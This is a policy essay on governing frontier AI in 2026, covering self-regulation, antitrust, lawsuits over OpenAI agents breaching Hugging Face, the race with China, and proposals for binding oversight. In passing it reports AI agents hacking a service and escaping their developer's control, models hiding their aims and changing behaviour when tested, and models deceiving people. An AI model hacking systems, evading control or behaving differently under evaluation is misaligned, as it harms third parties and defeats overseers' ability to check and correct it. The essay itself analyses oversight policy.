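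Deadlock in Congress also makes self-regulation harder. If the leading developers agreed not to release any model until it passed a shared safety test, they would be competitors agreeing to hold back products, which could raise antitrust problems. Gavoor calls antitrust the central legal limit on private governance. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may deter developers from testing models jointly, sharing information or pooling resources, even where the benefit is clear. Competition agencies could ease that fear by publishing guidance, but companies that wanted certainty would probably still need help from Congress.

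### What keeps companies honest without a regulator

Hemphill and Longstreet admit that soft law lacks effective enforcement and has to rely on incentives. One incentive is the threat of government regulation. Gavoor writes that companies govern themselves "in part to stave off federal or state intervention". Broad preemption would remove much of that threat, so advocates of self-regulation who rely on the threat should be wary of asking Congress to block state laws.

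Reputation also gives developers a reason to be careful, because a record of accidents may lose them customers, staff and political allies. According to the Associated Press report *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), Anthropic listed "reputational harm" among the possible results of failing to keep its safety measures in step with its models. It also named a serious incident at any frontier developer as a risk to its own business. Companies that suffer for each other's accidents have a reason to police one another, but a careless developer will bear only part of the damage to the industry's reputation.

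Business customers can ask for more than the public can. A bank that buys an AI agent may insist on test results, audit rights and compensation if the agent leaks passwords. It will press hard for protection against its own losses, but has less reason to care about people outside the contract. A powerful customer may even put market pressure on a company for keeping a restriction. In February 2026 Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned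 the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere.

Insurers could in principle act as private regulators. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident will charge a careless developer more, require safeguards or refuse cover. This works for losses that an insurer can estimate and afford. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic incident might exceed what any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", could pay.

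The same limit applies to any system that relies on a company's fear of losing money. If a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $50 billion. But the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $5 billion, and owners who cared only about money would spend no more than that to remove the risk. Advocates can reply that founders and staff also care about staying alive and doing right. Many surely do, but that argument depends on the character of particular people, so it would not reassure anyone about a company run by someone else.

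Investors have unusually good information about Anthropic. The company published its prospectus, the document it must file before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page document, compared with 38 in SpaceX's. Anthropic warned that it might develop models too quickly to put adequate safety measures in place, and that its ability to measure whether its models behave as intended "may decline" as they get better at hiding their aims. Shareholders can now ask what the directors are doing about such doubts, which a company could previously keep in its internal papers.

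Securities law required this candour, however, and a company that stays private doesn't have to disclose as much. Investors also read the filing for risks to their own money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic wrote little about risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. A shareholder might welcome a gamble that would probably make a large profit, even though other people would bear most of the harm if it failed.

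### Lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach

Liability addresses that problem by making a company pay people it has harmed, including people who never dealt with it. Judges can apply long-standing general rules to new technology, so nobody has to predict how it will develop. The breach of Hugging Face is an early test of how well liability works for frontier AI.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026, the day of the accord. The group argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It relies on California's computer crime law and on a newer statute, in force since January. Under that statute, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Bot Mutiny, 2026,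 *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). The nonprofit wants the court to stop the agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a second case on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI removes some safeguards from models during testing and ran these agents in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. No court has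 yet ruled on the claims in either case.

Within four months of the breach, OpenAI faced two lawsuits that could force it to change how it tests models, and no AI regulator was involved, which gives advocates of self-regulation some encouragement. Bonta's claim that OpenAI misled the public is especially useful to them. He says the company had assured people that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. If he wins, voluntary promises could have legal force whenever a company misrepresents what it is doing. Developers might respond by keeping their promises or by making vaguer ones.

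The cases also show how much liability depends on government. A state official brought one of them, and the nonprofit's case relies on a statute that legislators wrote for AI. Congress could weaken both by preempting state law too broadly. Most defenders of self-regulation would accept this dependence because they object to new rules for AI developers, not to courts or general laws. But they would still have to decide whether a statute that removes a defence only for AI is such a rule.

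The suits' deterrent effect on other companies will depend partly on how much OpenAI has to pay. Bonta seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, plus any profits OpenAI made from the conduct. The penalties would total $200,000, a trivial sum for a frontier developer, if a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, but $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users. Other developers can't tell which figure to plan for and may not know for years.

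Self-regulation needs companies to look for their own failures and report them, and the threat of lawsuits can discourage both unless the law also requires disclosure. OpenAI's spokesman said the state had singled the company out over problems that other major developers also face, and described its response to the breach as "extensive and transparent", according to Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*. Bonta disputes that it was transparent, but some of the most damaging facts in his complaint came from OpenAI, including the count of more than 80 losses of control. A rival's lawyers could conclude that it is safer not to keep such a count.

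## The case that competition with China must come before regulation

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay proposing that AI developers slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed, and by the next day the four biggest AI labs had endorsed slowing down. House Speaker Mike Johnson replied on CNN that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*).

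Two days later, Johnson repeated this warning and told reporters that AI companies "can self-regulate" and "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China and harm national security.

Johnson added that companies should slow down if they want to. This is hard to reconcile with his warning, because an American slowdown gives China the same opportunity whether Congress orders it or the companies choose it. Company rules as strict as a law would delay development as much as the law would, and looser rules would reduce the danger less. Johnson could answer that companies can achieve the same safety with less delay, but that is a general argument for self-regulation, which would apply even if China had no AI industry.

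Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent takes a similar position. Asked in an Axios interview about executives who feared losing control of their models, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down" (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*).

Politicians usually make the race argument in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. Leadership in AI brings lasting military and economic advantage.
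2. Regulation slows the country that adopts it.
3. China will not slow down in step.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harms that regulation would prevent.

### What the leader would gain

President Trump puts the opening premise as "whoever wins AI wins". He said this at his golf resort in Ireland the day after Amodei's essay appeared, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He didn't explain what winning would mean. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, has been more explicit, warning that if China wins, it will "seize the moment and dominate us" (*Sen. Banks on AI*, Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026).

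Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, argues in *Will AI's Future be American?* (September 2025) that the values of the country that wins the AI race will spread with its technology. He expects an American victory to tie AI around the world to liberty and the rule of law, and fears that a Chinese victory would lead to a global order of state surveillance and coercion.

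Few of these politicians explain why the advantage would last. Curtis reports in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* that in April 2026 Bessent thought the United States was only three to six months ahead. Even a lead that short could matter a great deal at the right moment. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, is skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. A country that had such a model three months before its rivals could repair its own systems and break into theirs before they had repaired them. Most of that advantage would disappear once the rivals caught up, but they could not take back any secrets they had lost. A short lead might also grow if the leading country used its models to speed up its own AI research.

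Other advantages look less durable. Bessent told Axios that many Chinese models are 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones and that people can import them anywhere in the world. If he is right, a foreign company can get a good model without buying it from the country that is ahead.

### What rules would cost

Vice President JD Vance made the best-known statement of the second premise at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off, according to The Hill's *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit*. Few people favour excessive regulation, so the disagreement is about which rules are excessive. Vance did support some rules, calling for international regulation that "fosters the creation of AI technology rather than strangles it", as quoted by The Journal. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open,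 Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, also notes Vance's remark that his approach didn't mean all safety concerns "go out the window".

Cruz credits the light rules of the 1990s with decades of American dominance of the internet, and he says that rigid rules on electronic medical records are keeping researchers from developing AI tools that could save lives. His remedy is the SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, which would let a company ask for a waiver of up to two years from a federal rule that stood in its way. In return, the company would have to reduce risks to health and consumers and report any unexpected incidents to the agency.

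The medical records example plausibly shows regulation slowing the use of AI. It is much weaker evidence that regulation slows frontier developers, because a rule on patient records may keep a product out of hospitals without delaying the training of the next large model. Cruz also opposes state AI laws because, he says, existing criminal, contract and consumer protection laws already cover AI. If they do, the state laws would be redundant regardless of competition with China.

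### Whether China would slow down too

As evidence of China's intentions, Cruz cites Beijing's plan, published in the summer of 2025, to put AI into 90% of China's economy. He links it to the country's goal of becoming the dominant force in AI by 2030. The plan's ambitions are mostly about using AI. A factory can run well on a year-old model, so China could pursue the plan even if its developers agreed to pause work on more powerful models.

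The talks between the two governments are better evidence. Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in May 2026 to formal discussions on AI. By November, Bessent was describing a dialogue in which the two sides would share how they test advanced models before release and communicate about serious incidents. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

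So far, the third premise holds for a slowdown but is weaker for testing. If both countries tested their models before release, the United States would lose little ground by requiring tests, although exchanging practices falls far short of requiring them. Garekar (2026) points out in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that China also has its own regulatory programme.

Bessent has another argument against slowing first and hoping that China follows. He said in June that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead" (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On this view, the lead gives the United States bargaining power, which a unilateral slowdown would give up before China had offered anything. Bessent has a point, but a government that values the lead for this reason should be willing to trade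 some of it for an agreement that makes both countries' models safer.

### Weighing the two dangers

In the same June speech, Bessent called China getting ahead "the biggest risk to AI", ranking it above safety or job losses. Trump goes further and says that winning would help to address the technology's risks. He also dismisses some warnings as being about "things that won't happen". Anyone who agrees will find the fourth premise easy to accept, because on that view regulation would prevent very little harm.

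Bessent's comments on Chinese models suggest a better reason to accept it. He worries about open models, which anyone can download and adapt, because they come "without guardrails". Strict American rules could make the world less safe if they drove customers to those models. But the models are already available while the United States is ahead, so keeping the lead will not get rid of them. Bessent said the country needed to worry more about "resilience and defense" and not only about reaching the frontier.

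Whether a rule is worthwhile depends on how much it changes the chance of each danger, as well as on how bad each danger is. Suppose a testing rule raised the chance of China overtaking the United States by one percentage point and lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe by two. The rule would be worth having unless losing the lead were more than twice as bad as the catastrophe. Nobody knows the real numbers, but someone could agree with Bessent about which risk is biggest and still support the rule.

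The lead also offers little protection against some of the harms. If an American developer lost control of a dangerous model, Americans could suffer even though their country was ahead.

Bessent seems to have given safety more weight after the summer's incidents. In October he told Axios that the administration wanted "safe acceleration". He said government reviews of models were voluntary for now, but the administration reserved the right to intervene if a lab pressed on despite safety concerns. This suggests he does not think falling behind is always the greater danger.

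### Three conclusions of different strength

People use the race argument to support three conclusions. Each depends on all four premises in some form, but the stronger conclusions require a much stronger version of the claim that regulation slows a country down.

| Conclusion | What it would rule out | What its supporters have to show about delay |
|---|---|---|
| No moratorium | A government order to halt development | That a halt would use up much of the lead |
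| No rules that delay releases | Compulsory testing or approval before launch | That holding back finished models costs the country something important |
| No binding rules | Also compulsory incident reports, published safety frameworks and audits | That even rules with no effect on release dates slow developers appreciably |

The argument is strongest against a moratorium. A halt slows development by definition, and by Bessent's estimate a six-month halt would erase the entire lead if Chinese developers kept working at the same pace. If both countries halted, the gap would stay the same, so the argument depends heavily on China continuing. It also depends on how dangerous the technology is. A halt would give up more of the lead than any lighter rule, but it might also prevent more harm, so someone who took Amodei's warnings seriously enough could accept everything Johnson says about China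 and still want a halt.

Rules that delay releases are harder to argue against. Suppose the government made developers hold every finished American model for 30 days of testing. The lead in released models would shrink by 30 days once and then stay the same, provided that developers kept working on their next model during the tests. If the lead is three to six months, that one-time loss would be between a sixth and a third of it.

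The delay might do even less military harm, because the armed forces could use a model before the public did. The main losses would be companies' sales and feedback from users, so supporters of this conclusion have to argue that these losses would slow later research or lead foreign customers to buy from China. Their case would be much stronger against a licensing system that let officials delay a model indefinitely.

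The race argument is weakest as a case against all binding rules. California's S.B. 53 requires incident reports, for example, but writing one doesn't stop a company from releasing its next model. Opponents can reasonably object that paperwork takes up engineers' time, or that light rules tend to grow into heavy ones. But the lost time needs to be measured, and legislators who accept a light rule now can still vote against a heavier one later.

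Johnson does not go this far. On the day he said companies can regulate themselves, he also told reporters, "I think you need independent auditors", and called for transparency from developers. He didn't say whether a law should require either, and the accord two weeks later made the use of auditors voluntary. Still, Congress could make audits compulsory without contradicting his case against a moratorium.

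The September debate often blurred this distinction. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports that Johnson faced calls to cancel the House recess and pass a law on AI safeguards. He answered that Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium", a much more drastic measure than most safeguards. His other reasons for waiting included the companies' disagreement about what the rules should be and his view that Congress was "less qualified" than they were to understand the technology. Those are reasons to draft a law carefully with expert help, and they are not specific to China. He did say that he would recall members for a vote "if we had a solution".

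### Earlier uses against antitrust and privacy law

Technology companies were warning about China well before anyone proposed a law on frontier AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the largest technology companies, has traced how those companies and their allies used the warning to argue against other kinds of regulation.

An early example appears in the notes Mark Zuckerberg brought to a congressional hearing in April 2018, which a press photographer captured. They included a response in case anyone suggested breaking up Facebook, which was that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Sheryl Sandberg, then the company's chief operating officer, made a similar point in 2019, saying that China's large technology companies were "not going to be broken up".

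By 2021 the argument had shifted to national security. That year the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper opposing a set of antitrust bills in Congress. The association objected, among other things, that limits on mergers would bind American companies but not their foreign rivals. Twelve former senior security officials then signed a letter making a similar argument. Politico later found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or otherwise linked to large technology companies.

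Industry made the same case against privacy rules. Zuckerberg said in 2018 that requiring consent for facial recognition risked letting Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2022 Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, argued that a federal privacy bill could make American companies less competitive in the "global race with China" over AI. He used the argument against AI rules in the Chamber's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Sen. Cruz for Light Touch Approach to AI Regulation* (2025), saying that securing American leadership in AI requires "freedom and innovation, not heavy-handed regulation".

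AI Now objects that these claims misdescribed China. Around the time of the 2021 lobbying, the Chinese government was cracking down on Alibaba and Tencent, two of the country's largest technology companies, for breaking antitrust rules, and was developing data protection laws. AI Now claims only that these laws limited what Chinese companies could do with personal data, not that they were adequate or well enforced. President Biden also rejected the economic reasoning in his executive order of July 2021, which called for answering foreign monopolies with more competition at home rather than tolerance of American monopolies.

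Congress passed neither the antitrust bills that the lobby group attacked nor the 2022 privacy bill, so nobody found out whether they would have helped Chinese companies.

AI Now calls it cynical to use the race with China as an argument against antitrust law. That may be a fair description of some of the people who did so, but an argument can benefit the person making it and still be true. Zuckerberg wanted to keep Facebook in one piece, which is a good reason to ask for evidence beyond his word, but a break-up might still have helped Chinese companies.

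People have used the argument against merger limits, consent requirements for facial recognition and now AI safety law. In its general form, it would count against any rule that costs an American company money, so it can't help a legislator choose between rules unless its supporters also say how long each rule would delay American companies and whether Chinese companies face a similar one.

Suspicion about motives also fits the 2026 debate less well than earlier ones. In September the heads of the leading AI companies asked to slow down, while elected politicians cited China. According to Garekar, some of Trump's allies called the executives' warnings self-serving, so each side has now accused the other of hiding its real interests.

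Experts quoted in the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, say that Americans who want to slow down AI and those who oppose a moratorium share the aim of containing China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). The newspaper has its own reasons to say so, but it also argues that Amodei's essay was meant to protect the American lead. If that is right, he and Johnson agree that the lead matters and differ over how much of it to risk for safety.

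## The case for binding government oversight

Oversight is binding when the law requires a company to do something and a public body can punish it for refusing. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Brookings Institution, September 2026), Wheeler stresses that AI companies need to make decisions that serve the public interest. Good intentions may not be enough for that, because a company answers to its owners and customers, but its mistakes can also hurt other people. Supporters of binding oversight therefore don't have to believe that AI developers are dishonest, or that officials understand the models better than the engineers who built them.

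### Harm to people outside the company

A large AI accident would be an extreme example of an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Dario Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of badly behaved AI agents could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Suppose a month of extra testing would cost a developer $1 billion in sales and lower the chance of a $300 billion accident by one percentage point. On average, the testing would save society $3 billion, so the delay would be worth it. But if the developer expected to pay for only a tenth of the damage, testing would save it $300 million, and a developer that cared only about money would skip it.

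Lawsuits only partly close this gap, and they come after the harm, whereas a law can require the month of testing before anyone gets hurt. Amodei wants to keep liability but rejects the view that "liability is enough alone to ensure safety" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

Regulators, by contrast, have an incentive to be too cautious, because an official who delays a useful model bears almost none of the harm to the people it would have helped. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The externality argument is therefore a good reason to expect companies to take too much risk when left alone, but legislators can't use it to determine how much delay is right.

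### Tests that a company sets for itself

A company that writes its own safety test can make the test easier when the result is inconvenient. Without cheating, it can raise the level of ability that counts as dangerous, test for fewer things or leave an awkward result out of its report. Anthropic's published risk reports and model descriptions run to hundreds of pages, yet Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took that line as an admission that a long report may be incomplete.

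Outside evaluators are the usual remedy, but a company that admits them voluntarily can also send them away. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that supervisors sit inside banks only because the government requires it. He also asks who would pay an evaluator with a desk at Anthropic, where he sees entry-level jobs advertised at around $400,000 a year. If the company's own backers match that salary, the evaluator depends on them. An evaluator who earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. Karpf quotes another critic, who says that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

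Karpf compares the likely result to the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Securities law already required Enron to have an outside auditor, and the auditor failed anyway. Congress then created a public board to inspect audit firms. Karpf draws a slightly different conclusion from the comparison, but if AI is similar, a law that only requires companies to hire evaluators will achieve little unless someone independent also checks the evaluators.

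### Rules without public consent

Companies' safety policies affect people who had no part in writing them. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) writes that "no one voted for" the race to build machines that replace human workers. Amodei had written that AI needs "to be governed by legitimate democratic processes", but Lovely considers what Amodei's company is doing incompatible with that.

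Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, offers a more systematic way to examine the complaint. His paper, published in April, draws six tests of legitimate authority from political theory:

- **Legitimacy:** those in charge give public reasons that the people affected could reasonably accept.
- **Accountability:** an independent body can see what happened, demand an explanation and impose consequences.
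- **Corrigibility:** someone outside has enough power to correct or halt the AI system.
- **Non-domination:** affected people can effectively challenge decisions about them.
- **Subsidiarity:** decisions happen at the lowest level that can handle them.
- **Resilience:** the arrangement has backups and doesn't collapse when one part fails.

Rost applies these tests to six arrangements, from software that advises judges on sentencing to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers, and rates each as strong, adequate, strained or failing. He includes the commitments because they are "the actually operative governance mechanism for the most capable AI systems". He rates American regulation of medical devices that use AI as strong on accountability. The Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, keeps a public database of adverse events, and can order recalls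 or withdraw its approval.

The White House accord does badly on the same test because it gives no outside body the right to see the audits, demand an explanation or impose a penalty, all rights that a statute could grant.

Across Rost's six cases, legitimacy and non-domination were under strain more consistently than corrigibility and resilience. Rost cautions that the ratings are one person's judgments, and that six cases can't show whether an arrangement struggles because the AI is so capable or because the arrangement was badly designed. The cause matters because better laws can repair bad design, but a government inspector would have as much trouble as a private one with some problems that capable AI creates. For example, some recent models detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour.

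Defenders of the present approach can fairly say that it has some democratic backing, since an elected president chose it and elected members of Congress declined to replace it. Voters can remove those politicians, and in November they took both houses of Congress away from the president's party. But under a purely voluntary system, neither voters nor the people they elect can amend a company's safety framework.

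### Developers who refuse to join

A voluntary agreement doesn't bind companies that don't sign it. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign the accord, for example, and a new developer could reach the frontier next year without promising anything. A law applies to every developer that meets its definition, including the one that cares least about safety, whose models may be the most dangerous.

The definition then has to cover that developer. A threshold based on training computation may miss a company that reaches a dangerous level of ability with little computation. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to avoid this problem in a bill he introduced in July 2026. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes the bill as defining frontier models by what they can do. Under that definition, though, a developer may not know whether the law covers its model until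 it has tested it.

Congress can regulate a Chinese company's sales in the United States, but it can't send inspectors into a data centre in China. So the argument is much more useful for showing why American developers should all be under one set of rules than for showing how to deal with foreign ones.

### Amodei's plan for slowing down

The best-known recent call for outside oversight is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) by Amodei, who heads a company that such oversight would bind. He gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He thinks this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The damage was small, but he expects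 that more capable agents with the same faults could do far more harm.

He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those problems directly. He believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk, though this is an informed guess and he offers no calculation to support it.

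His plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outsiders continuing access like that of its employees. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance without checks. Some of this would need government help because of antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.
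3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

The evaluators come first because the other steps depend on them. A rival who can't see the training has little reason to trust a promise to slow it down. Anthropic committed to this step at once and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies.

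In November Amodei moved further towards legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still opposes a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with much of the proposed law but considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks a law that brought every developer up to them would not be enough.

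### Why a company would ask for regulation

Amodei may simply believe what he writes, and Karpf, one of his sharper critics, thinks he does. But a cautious company also has a commercial reason to want binding rules. If Anthropic spends three months on extra tests while its rivals release their models, it loses customers, and it would lose far fewer if the law made every company run those tests.

AI companies may also support regulation because it hurts their competitors more. Karpf says Amodei has consistently asked for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as compulsory testing of a kind the company already does. Such a rule would cost Anthropic almost nothing extra, while a smaller company would have to hire staff and build the tests from scratch. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed but warns against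 leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI has tried to shape federal regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI published its own plan for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders.

The charge fits some parts of Anthropic's record better than others. In 2024, Anthropic at first opposed S.B. 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill. It later said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was "not certain of this", according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. Anthropic seems to like regulation most when it can influence the terms.

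The November essay is harder to explain as self-interest. A company that wanted protection from regulation would ask Congress to override state laws and to shield anyone who complied from lawsuits. Amodei instead wants federal law to be mainly a floor that states can build on, and he says that obeying AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from liability. Karpf's September complaint that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself also looks weaker now that Amodei has proposed a statute.

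Revenue thresholds like those in California and New York exempt Anthropic's smallest rivals, although a company just above the threshold would still feel the cost more than Google would. Whether a rule helps Anthropic is a poor measure of whether the rule is good. Requiring companies to test whether their models can help someone make biological weapons could be good policy even if it also helped Anthropic, and Congress can ask independent experts to write the details.

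### Bills in Congress and laws in the states

Two senators, one from each party, tried to pass binding rules in September 2026. Warner's bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. A bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require developers of advanced AI to install a kill switch for emergencies. Neither bill has become law, but California and New York have enacted laws on frontier AI.

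| Measure | Main duties on developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warner's bill | Give the board access to models 45 days before release; report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours in some cases | Not passed; Ted Cruz blocked it on 29 September |
| Kennedy's bill | Install an emergency kill switch | Not passed; the Senate blocked an attempt to speed it up in September |
| California's S.B. 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 |
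| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Enacted; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected on the same day that Trump and the companies signed the accord. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner intends to keep trying. Earlier in the month, Kennedy had tried and failed to get his bill considered faster, according to *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill* (Mark, 2026). Neither bill came to an ordinary vote, so these defeats don't show that most senators oppose the bills. Like the FRONTIER Act, both will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

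A kill switch would help most with a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer could shut it down there. It would do little about copies that other people had already downloaded or stolen. Access before release lets officials find a dangerous ability before the public can use it, but their power to act on the finding depends on the bill. In July, Sen. Warner's office (2026) presented an earlier proposal that would make testing mandatory but leave incident reports voluntary. King & Spalding explains that under this proposal, the government could examine a model and offer guidance but couldn't stop its release or make the company fix problems found in testing.

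Some senators wanted to go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let federal officials block unsafe models, place a legal duty on AI companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm (a "duty of care"), and override state AI laws. By late September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported doubts that senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. Trump's opposition made agreement harder, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

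The House's FRONTIER Act is less ambitious about releases but has a broad rule on incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, explains that a developer would have 72 hours to report any loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. The rule would also cover unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are all anyone needs to copy it. Near misses are valuable to regulators, as they are in aviation, because they reveal a fault before it kills anyone.

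The state laws show how modest binding oversight can be. California can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework, which makes the framework a legal duty. But the developer writes the framework and can later lower its standards, as long as it publishes the change. The Future of Privacy Forum found that a House draft closely followed the state laws in requiring companies to review their frameworks each year and publish any material change within 30 days.

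The outside audit requirement that California's legislators dropped from S.B. 53 was light. The July 2025 version of the bill that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) analysed called for yearly audits, starting only in 2030 to give an AI auditing industry time to grow.

The penalties are also small. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would hardly influence a developer that stood to lose $1 billion in sales from a month's delay. The June draft in the House had the same figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and still drew industry complaints about its "aggressive auditing regime". Laws like these make it easier to find out what companies are doing, but they do much less to correct the financial incentive that makes supporters want regulation.

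### Whether the government can do the job

Opponents say officials lack the expertise to oversee frontier AI, and they can find plenty of evidence at the federal testing centre. The centre, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News in November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The whole budget would cover 25 entry-level employees of the kind Anthropic is hiring, at $400,000 each. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since.

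This is mostly due to underinvestment, which Congress could reverse. OpenAI has itself asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Officials also don't need to match a developer's engineers to test models or investigate an accident.

The objection that laws go out of date quickly is harder to answer. Amodei makes it himself in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The problem is worse for some rules than for others. A speed limit on AI research would be far more likely to need constant revision than a duty to report a loss of control, which will still make sense when today's models are obsolete.

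The hardest objection concerns independence. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a news report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

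The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. Critics fear that the White House could have findings changed or played down to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but if the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has interfered. The Associated Press contrasts it with the federal car safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results.

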